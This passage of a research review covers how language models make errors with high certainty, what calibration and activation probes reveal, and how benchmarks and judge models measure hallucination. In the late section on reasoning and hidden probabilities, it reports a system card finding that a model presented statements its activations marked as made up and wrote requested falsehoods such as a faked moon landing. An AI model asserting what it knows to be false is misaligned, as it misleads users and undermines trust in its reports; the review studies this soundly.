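Fixing the false-alarm rate and reporting recall for each kind of error is more useful. Darshan and colleagues did this for a detector that combines agreement among answers with other signals from LLaDA. They set the cutoff so that the detector flagged at most 30 percent of correct answers. Brackets show the number of errors in each group, calculated from the published shares.

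| Dataset | Recall on all errors | Recall on repeated errors | Recall on varied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66% | 58% (387) | 92% (113) |
| HotpotQA | 69% | 63% (404) | 85% (174) |
| PopQA | 88% | 84% (423) | 94% (227) |

Given the group sizes, Wilson's formula puts recall on TriviaQA between 53 and 63 percent for repeated errors and between 86 and 96 percent for varied ones, so the difference is much too large to be chance. Like the CM-Score, these recall figures would mean little without the false-alarm rate.

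A report should also include the abstention rate, the share of all questions left unanswered. In the invented test it is 22 percent. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of repairing 916 flagged answers. Deleting the unsupported claims reduced measured hallucinations the most, while rewriting them kept the most content. A score that counts only hallucinations would always favour deletion, just as one that counts only right answers favours guessing.

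Replies such as "I don't know" need a separate count because studies classify them in opposite ways. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama declined 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, and those replies made up more than a quarter of its counted errors. *CHORD* (2026) groups abstentions with correct answers. A detector that gave every "I don't know" a high suspicion score would be rated better under the first rule and worse under the second.

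These standards don't require an enormous test. Researchers can collect extra high-certainty errors until they have several hundred, measure the AUROC for each kind of error against the same right answers, and weight the results by how common each kind is in normal use. Someone whose own model makes half of its errors with high certainty can use that share as the weight instead, if the scores for each kind carry over to that model. For the invented method, the overall AUROC would be 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.64.

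## Why would a model be certain of a wrong answer, and do its internal states show it?

Measuring high-certainty errors separately shows how many a method misses, but fixing them requires knowing where the certainty comes from. Researchers have proposed at least four sources: falsehoods in the training text, strong associations that override a rarer fact, names that only seem familiar, and the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and several could affect the same answer.

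### What certainty measures

Certainty signals describe how concentrated a model's answers are. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, define this for multiple-choice questions as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Suppose a question about Greenland's national animal has four options, and the model gives "Arctic fox" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. If it gave "polar bear" 0.97 instead, its consistency would still be 0.88, because the formula doesn't contain the right answer. Token probabilities and semantic entropy don't contain it either.

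Answers a model is certain of are still usually right, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Training on raw text penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70 percent on many questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. Its average penalty for dividing probability between that answer and all others is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60 percent would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell roughly how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

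In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered without reasoning first. But calibration is measured across many questions, so a well-calibrated model can still be certain of a wrong answer to some of them.

### Falsehoods in the training text

If nine out of ten relevant passages in the training text named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, the same penalty would push the model towards giving the fox a probability of 90 percent. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text, whether or not the text is true.

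The simplest explanation for an error made with certainty is that the model learned a falsehood from its training text, but in these studies that is only a conjecture. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and Simhi and colleagues list memorised falsehoods as a possible cause when a model lacks the right knowledge but is certain of its wrong answer. Neither group traced particular errors to false statements in the training text. A learned falsehood can't fully explain a CM error, since the model can give the right answer.

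### Associations that override a rarer fact

A model can also learn to make errors from training text that is entirely true. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on statements built from random tokens. Paired statements shared some wording but had different endings, and one of each pair appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other. When the researchers prompted a model with the start of the rarer statement, it sometimes gave the ending of the more common one.

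They divided the rate of these mistakes by the rate at which the model recalled the common statement correctly. This relative error rate R followed

R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is how many times as often the common statement appeared, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. The rate also rose with model size and with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinctive part. In the paper's example from ordinary language, a model that is asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

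This is good causal evidence, since the researchers controlled both the truth and the frequency of the training statements. But they measured how often the errors occurred, not how certain the model was. They also didn't test whether the model could reliably recall the rarer statement when given a different prompt, which the definition of a CM error requires.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for associations in ordinary pretrained models. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 statements to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". After each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classified the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. "Chicago"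 would be an associated error, because Obama's name often appears near it.

Of LLaMA's 8,787 errors, 16 percent were associated. Associated errors were much more common for well-known subjects: they made up 14 percent of all answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, but 1 percent for those with the fewest. Unassociated errors made up 34 percent of answers about the most-viewed subjects and 94 percent for the least-viewed.

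The researchers then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
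| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Answer probability did not help detect associated errors, and probes were only moderately better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. They acknowledge that some of the similarity between associated errors and right answers follows from how they sorted the errors, but they also found the similarity when they disturbed parts of the model that the sorting hadn't used.

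The high scores on unassociated errors also warrant some caution. Predicting from Wikipedia page views alone gave a score of 0.87 for LLaMA, so a probe could score well on these errors mostly by recognising obscure subjects.

Associations can therefore produce errors that look as certain as right answers. It is still a conjecture that they cause CM errors in particular, because Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether the models could name Honolulu when asked differently.

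### Names that seem familiar

A model might also attempt an answer because it recognises a name, even if it knows little about the person or thing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. They found one feature in Gemma 2 that was active on known names, such as the song "Yellow Submarine", and another that was active on unknown names, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

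They then changed these features while the chat version answered 100 questions about unknown players, films, songs and cities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model raised refusals to almost 100 percent. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered refusals slightly, and the model invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

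*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger effect in the newer Gemma-4-12B. Steering along a single familiarity direction could make the model refuse every question about well-known athletes, or refuse none about unknown and invented ones.

These experiments show that a familiarity signal helps determine whether a model answers or refuses, but not how often it causes errors in normal use. Such errors would be most likely for names that a model recognises but knows little about, and Ferrando and colleagues left out names that fell between known and unknown. Their steering was also very strong, at about twice the usual size of the activations. Even if familiarity causes many errors, most of them would come from missing knowledge, so familiarity is a weaker explanation for CM errors.

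### What instruction tuning changes

The training that turns base models into chat assistants makes them more accurate but less well calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, running the tuned versions with and without the chat format (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's). The gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged from their published results, was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.22 with it. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points in total.

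The kind of tuning seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the base model after training on example responses, and that second version after further training on preferences between responses. Only the version with preference training was badly miscalibrated.

Their theory fits this result. Training on example responses uses the same −ln p penalty as training on raw text, but training on rewards or preferences doesn't. Suppose "polar bear" has a 60 percent chance of being right, "Arctic fox" has a 40 percent chance, and a right answer scores one point. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If it always answers "polar bear", it averages 0.6. Training on this reward therefore favours complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40 percent of the time.

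Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own. They showed the same answer either in the model's message or in the user's, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the model's "own" answer was on average 16 points higher with P(True) and 27 points higher when the model chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". This could help explain why models so often approve high-certainty errors during self-reflection, though the experiment didn't test those errors separately.

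Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration, but that doesn't prove the models got better at spotting errors. The researchers asked about all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. An overconfident model would therefore look better calibrated if its confidence fell by the same amount for every answer.

Tuning may distort how a model expresses certainty more than it removes the underlying information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) took directions linked to confidence from base models and used them to change the tuned versions' stated confidence. This worked in all three model families tested.

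Experiments firmly establish that tuning harms calibration, but tuning can't be the original source of high-certainty errors, because Simhi and colleagues found them in base models too. Poor calibration also doesn't always make errors harder to detect, as Tomani and colleagues showed with Llama 2 on TriviaQA.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If a model's certainty is a poor guide to its errors, developers could train it to predict them directly. Yax and colleagues tried this with ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from medicine, arithmetic and a range of academic subjects. Before answering each question, the model had to predict the probability that it had given to the correct option before the added training. The researchers trained a small set of added weights and a probe that turned the model's final activations into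 this prediction.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics held out from training. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of training because the measure of confidence also changed, from a written number to a probe, but the improvement appeared for every model and dataset.

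However, the predictions sometimes tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. With Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, they correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, the predicted accuracy was high. It never fell below 25 percent, the chance level for four options, although true accuracy was often close to zero.

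Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with predictions correlating at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. This is probably because the arithmetic test questions were very similar to those in training, while the medical test covered separate topics such as ophthalmology. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and other subjects, predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions were closer to consistency when the questions were less similar to the training data.

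A model can learn from labelled errors that it tends to fail at a certain kind of multiplication, much as an outside observer could. That doesn't help with an unfamiliar subject, where the model can still use how concentrated its own answers are as a clue. Training on labelled errors may therefore have the same weakness as ordinary certainty scores on subjects the labels don't cover.

This also matters for the probes that did best on CM errors, because Simhi and colleagues trained and tested them on halves of the same datasets. Those probes read activations after the answer instead of before it, and these may carry more information about errors. But showing that the probes detect errors on distant subjects would require testing them there.

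### What probes find in the activations

Earlier work suggested that activations hold a good deal of information that the output doesn't show. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that much of it is in the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. For instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe on the last token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe on the last token of the whole response and 0.75 for the best score based on the model's raw outputs.

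They also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model would make over 30 samples. The probes identified questions with more than ten different answers quite well, with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. Questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time were among the hardest to identify, with AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.67. These probes had to separate one category from all the others, including other errors, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those for telling right answers from wrong ones.

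The probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on TriviaQA could help with other factual questions, but probes rarely beat a score based on the model's raw outputs when the tasks required different skills. The researchers also reversed any AUROC below 0.5, so a probe that ranked answers backwards on a new task still counted as partly successful. They concluded that models have several task-specific signals of truth instead of one universal signal.

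One result does support the idea that models contain unused knowledge. When the probe chose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some categories where the model usually answered wrongly. Choosing among samples only works if at least one is right, so it can't correct an error that the model repeats in all 30.

### Detecting an error and predicting its effect

A more recent study, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), reports near-perfect detection that turned out to have little practical use. The researchers gave small Llama and Qwen models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some, they replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten, and the model had to continue from that number.

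They measured detection and failure prediction. Detection means telling whether a conversation contains an inserted error. Failure prediction uses only conversations that contain one, and means telling whether the final answer is wrong with the error and right without it. The table gives the AUROCs, with the best surface signal (a score computed from token probabilities) for comparison.

| Model | Detection, probe | Detection, best surface signal | Failure prediction, same probe |
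|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The two results can differ because the error is detected in text the model has already read, while whether the model fails depends on what it writes next. It may build on the wrong number or work out the right one again, and its activations can show the inserted error clearly in both cases.

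The probe's training also made a gap likely. Goel and colleagues trained the probe only to separate conversations with an inserted error from clean ones. Every conversation in the failure test has an inserted error, and they did not train the probe to rank the harmful errors above the harmless ones. A probe trained on final outcomes might do better.

The result is harder to interpret because a model counted as failing only when an inserted error changed its answer from right to wrong. Without reasoning, the models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems. The problems they missed couldn't count as failures, so they fell into the same group as problems where the model recovered. The chance-level scores therefore show that the probe couldn't predict which inserted errors would cause a failure, but not whether it could separate right final answers from wrong ones.

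Acting on the probe's warnings helped only a little. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, adding an instruction to recheck the work corrected no answers. Regenerating the previous step corrected 21 answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong corrected four answers and made one correct answer wrong.

An inserted arithmetic error is also easier to detect than a typical factual error, because the conversation contains the numbers needed to check it. A question about Greenland contains nothing that contradicts the answer "Arctic fox". The detection scores above 0.98 therefore don't show how well a probe would detect CM errors.

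### What this means for repairs

Better calibration is useful, particularly for tuned models. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to recalibrate the tuned one without labelled answers. But recalibration that only rescales a certainty score can't separate a wrong answer from a right one with the same score. To separate them, a confidence-based method needs a new source of disagreement, such as a second model, a document, or the model's own answers to differently worded prompts.

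The causes suggest more specific prompt changes than a general request for accuracy. If an association outweighs part of the question, the new prompt should give that part more weight. Zhang and colleagues do something similar without rewriting the prompt. Their program hides individual words, checks how the next-token probabilities change, and strengthens the influence of words the model had underweighted. In the North Korea example, it would strengthen "singer". The method improved factual accuracy by 13 to 28 percent on three test sets. If the model rates its own answers too highly, a self-check could present the answer as someone else's, although the effect of this on high-certainty errors still needs testing.

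Refusal training works much better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse unassociated errors, and it then refused 82 percent of new ones. It also refused 28 percent of associated errors and 29.5 percent of questions it had answered correctly, so it had not learned to tell associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised their refusal rate to only 33 percent.

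Probes may find errors that certainty scores miss. Unlike most certainty scores and prompts, though, they need access to the model's activations, a large set of labelled answers, and new training for each model and often for each type of task. The labelled answers must include enough high-certainty errors. Using a probe on a long response also requires finding the tokens that state the answer, which Orgad and colleagues did with another language model.

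## Do the findings hold for current models, longer answers and other tasks?

Simhi and colleagues compared confidence-based and prompt-based methods on six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using short-answer trivia questions. They also found high-certainty errors in a 27-billion-parameter model but didn't run the full comparison on it. The leading models of late 2026 store far more factual knowledge, usually reason before they answer, and run on their developers' servers, often with the token probabilities hidden. People also ask them for reports and summaries, where one answer can contain dozens of claims.

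Tests of these models mostly count right answers, wrong answers and refusals. They don't record how certain the model was of each wrong answer or check whether another prompt would have produced the right one. So they show that factual errors have become rarer, but not how many of the remaining ones are CM errors.

### Wrong answers and refusals

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, and a refusal counts as zero. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score of 67 in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), even though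 the revised test leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Progress on accuracy and on refusing has been uneven. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in results from Artificial Analysis, at 57 percent, but a net score of only 20. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67 percent and a net score of 43, as Artificial Analysis reported before the revision. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers:

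| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | About 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | About 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 9% | About 57% |

Wrong answers fell by two-thirds between the first row and the last. But when Fable 5.2 didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time.

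Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4 percent, so a leading model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The rate is not very informative by itself, though, because LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8 percent. A model that answered 10 of 100 questions correctly, got 7 wrong and refused the other 83 would be nearly useless but would have the same rate (7 of the 90 questions it did not answer correctly).

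Anthropic's tests show how the balance between answering and refusing can shift between model versions. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Without web search, Mythos 5.1 refused fewer AA-Omniscience questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two models' net scores were about the same. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements would have been better off with Mythos 5.

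The card gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 57, 14 points above Artificial Analysis's score for Fable 5.1. The safeguards, the grader or the prompt might explain the gap. Anthropic's use of only the public questions probably doesn't, since public and private questions produced nearly identical scores for 86 models on the revised test. Whatever the cause, a gap this size makes it risky to compare a developer's score with an outside one.

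Refusal rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* tests many models on 1,000 short factual questions. When the prompt contained only the question, the refusal rate was 82 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI added a short instruction that calls the task "a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a best guess. The average refusal rate fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent.

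Moon, in contrast, had made small open models abstain more often by adding a single line that allowed them to. Prompts evidently still strongly affect whether newer models answer at all. Neither result shows that a prompt makes a model decline the right questions, and Epoch AI's scores no longer help to test this, because the new instruction removes nearly all refusals.

Access to a search engine makes a large difference to accuracy. Google's FACTS tests, from December 2025, include one set of questions that models answer from memory and another that they answer with web search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent from memory and 83.8 percent with search. GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 and 73.2. The two sets contain different questions, so the gaps don't measure the benefit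 of search exactly. Claude's low score from memory may also include many refusals, since smaller Claude models often declined to answer in Epoch AI's test.

### Reasoning and hidden probabilities

Most certainty scores need either token probabilities, which developers of closed reasoning models often hide, or several sampled answers, which are expensive to get from these models. Token probabilities may not help even when they are available, because the final answer usually just repeats the conclusion the model reached in its reasoning. Finding out whether the model might have reached a different conclusion requires running its reasoning from the beginning several times.

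Sampling repeatedly can get expensive. On *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of deliberately easy questions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per question and Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 13,775. Developers count these tokens differently, but the gap is still very large. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, checking even a one-word answer with ten samples would cost about 2 cents at the low end and $1.38 at the high end.

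Repeated reasoning can also produce agreement on a wrong answer. Suppose a model that answers immediately would choose "Arctic fox" 60 percent of the time and "polar bear" 40 percent. If reasoning worked like writing nine drafts and keeping the most common answer, the model would choose "Arctic fox" 73 percent of the time. With 99 drafts, that would rise to about 98 percent, and ten samples would usually agree. Real reasoning isn't a simple vote, since the model may also recall something useful along the way. But any process that strengthens the model's most likely answer will make its samples agree more, even when that answer is wrong.

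It's less clear whether reasoning makes factual errors more common. Based on two public benchmarks, CodingFleet claims that reasoning modes raise hallucination rates two- to threefold in every model family. The evidence is weak, and the newest results from Artificial Analysis don't fit the claim very well. Across Fable 5.2's top three reasoning effort settings, from lowest to highest, accuracy rose from 77 to 78 to 79 percent, and wrong answers stayed at 12 or 13 percent. But all three settings involve a lot of reasoning, so the comparison can't show what would happen with none.

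Developers can still examine their own models' activations. For its system card, Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's activations in words. In some conversations, the activations of Mythos 5.1 seemed to represent a statement as made up while the model presented it as true. This suggests that at least one leading model contains the kind of information probes rely on. But the researchers mostly searched conversations that their monitoring had already flagged. They also used an early version of the model and give no detection rate.

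The card also describes falsehoods that a certainty cutoff wouldn't be expected to catch. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) asked for a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write it than other recent Claude models were. Its reasoning identified the claim as false and the request as low in harm. These are literally errors despite knowledge, but a better estimate of the model's certainty wouldn't help, because the model isn't mistaken about the facts.

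### Easy questions, asked many times

Kelly and colleagues' results are relevant to whether current models repeat their errors, although they tested neither confidence-based nor prompt-based methods. Their exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related variants. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, without letting it use tools.

The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The average fell to 85.8 percent when a group of four variants counted only if the model would get all four right four times in a row. Much of that drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers, since a model with an independent 99 percent chance of being right on each try would get 16 in a row only 85 percent of the time.

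The more interesting question is what happens after a model has failed once. The published averages allow a rough calculation:

chance that three more tries also fail = (share of questions failed four times in a row) / (share of single tries failed)

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, this ratio is 16.4/31.3, or about 52 percent. For Gemini 4 Carbon it is 3.0/4.4, or 68 percent. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable, it is 2.1/2.2, or about 95 percent, so asking again almost never helps with the few failures Astra has.

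That looks like Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of errors as models grow. I wouldn't rely on it heavily, though.

Astra's figure comes from about a dozen questions, and the models between the two extremes show no clear trend. Four failures could also be four different wrong answers, which semantic entropy would detect.

Rewording a question looks more promising than repeating it. Each of the 12 best models failed only one of the four variants in 61 to 85 percent of the groups where it failed any. But a variant may change the names, the picture or even the correct answer, so the right answer to one may be wrong for another. Switching models wouldn't always help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one group about spatial reasoning.

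The exam has other limits as evidence about factual errors. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, and misread images account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. They did not measure certainty scores or test prompts meant to prevent errors. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39 percent of the questions they failed, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. Without the same count for right answers, it is unclear whether the hedging was a useful warning.

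About 8 percent of the wrong answers resembled the overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues produced in their experiments. In these answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

### Long answers

A single certainty score is not much use for a biography of twenty sentences, because most of the sentences may be right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore adapted semantic entropy to work on one claim at a time:

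1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes questions that the claim would answer.
3. The original model answers those questions several times, with the original request and the part of the biography before the claim still in its prompt.
4. The program measures how much the new answers and the original claim differ in meaning, and flags the claim if they differ too much.

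Prompting methods can also work claim by claim, and chain-of-verification does something close to this. The computation needed grows quickly, since twenty claims with two questions each and five answers per question require 200 answers, not counting any reasoning.

Splitting an answer into separate claims still leaves high-certainty errors hard to detect. If the model assigns a high probability to the Arctic fox being Greenland's national animal, it will probably give the same answer to the new questions, and the claim will pass. The earlier part of the biography also stays in the prompt, so an error caused by it may recur in the new answers. Checking claims separately can also miss a contradiction between two of them or a misleading omission.

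False alarms also add up in longer answers. Suppose a biography has 19 right claims and one wrong one, and a detector flags 80 percent of wrong claims and 5 percent of right ones. On average it flags 0.8 wrong claims and 0.95 right ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are mistaken.

The share of claims that are wrong can differ considerably from the share of answers that contain a major error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* (2025) reports that 12.7 percent of the reasoning model o3's claims were wrong, while 22.0 percent of its answers contained at least one major wrong claim. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 percent.

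The topic affects error rates at least as much. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, seven models from the same period had error rates between 0.8 and 5.9 percent on LongFact-Concepts, which asks for long explanations of concepts, and between 3.7 and 37.7 percent on FActScore, which asks for biographies. Web search lowered the error rate on biographies considerably, from 3.7 to 1.0 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. None of these charts separates errors by how certain the model was, and the models are now more than a year old.

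### Supplied documents and judge models

When a model answers from a supplied document, an error usually means a claim that the document contradicts or doesn't support. The obvious check is to give a second model the document and the answer, and ask whether the claims follow from the document. The errors this catches are not the same as factual errors, since a claim can be true but unsupported, or false because the document is wrong.

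Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check and four others in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each, instead of writing an explanation. The researchers compared five such models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model that they asked to state its own probabilities, on 9,852 items from six datasets.

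The main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of bad answers that a judge flags and the share of good answers that it passes. Guessing scores 50 percent. The last two columns average over the five decision models. Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the accuracy, and the final column is the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Type of error | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol | Overconfidence | Ranking by confidence |
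|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.6% | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Invented or unverifiable claim | 82.7% | 82.0% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Conflicts with or lacks support in the document | 82.7% | 82.7% | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 77.1% | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1% | 78.9% | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The documents came from RAGTruth, the collection on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that 22 detection methods did little better than chance. The studies use different measures and set-ups, but it's not surprising that a judge given the document does better than a score based only on the model's confidence in its answer.

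The two models tied in the third row make opposite kinds of error. Perplexity Decider, the best decision model there, missed 31.5 percent of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of the good ones. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9 percent but wrongly flagged 28.8 percent. Out of 1,000 summaries, 100 of them bad, Perplexity Decider would catch about 68 of the bad ones and wrongly flag about 29 good ones, while GPT-6 Sol would catch about 94 and wrongly flag about 259.

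Contradictions within an answer were the easiest to miss. A decision model called jev missed 49 percent of them in one dataset and 81 percent in a dataset of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the differences between error types may be due to differences between datasets. All six judges did 12 to 18 points better on invented claims than on factual contradictions in a dataset where GPT-4o had inserted the errors, but they showed no consistent gap in a dataset of errors that models had made on their own.

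A judge's confidence applies to its own verdict, so it can still detect an error that the answering model made with high certainty. But judges also make high-confidence errors. For four of the five decision models, 10 to 30 percent of wrong verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9. The share was 47 percent for the fifth, GPT-6 Luna, and 69 percent for GPT-6 Sol.

Those shares partly reflect how often each judge reports high confidence. GPT-6 Sol reported confidence of at least 0.9 in 88 percent of its verdicts, so if its confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, about 88 percent of its errors would also have been at that level. The decision model clef had the lowest share of errors at that level, 10 percent, but it was that confident in only a quarter of its verdicts. Liu and colleagues also point out that GPT-6 Sol's figures are stated probabilities, which may not be comparable with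 the ones that decision models return.

Combining judges in a cascade, where the most accurate decision model passes its least confident verdicts to the next one, helped with some types of error. It raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on the first three types in the table, enough to match or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1 to 3 percent of its cost. The researchers chose the best settings on the same items they tested, but choosing them on separate items lowered the scores by at most about half a point. The cascade didn't help on answers that contradict themselves, and it added only 0.7 points on broken instructions.

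A cascade reconsiders only the verdicts the first judge was unsure of. If GPT-6 Luna came first and sent the other judges every verdict with a confidence below 0.9, they would still not see 47 percent of its errors.
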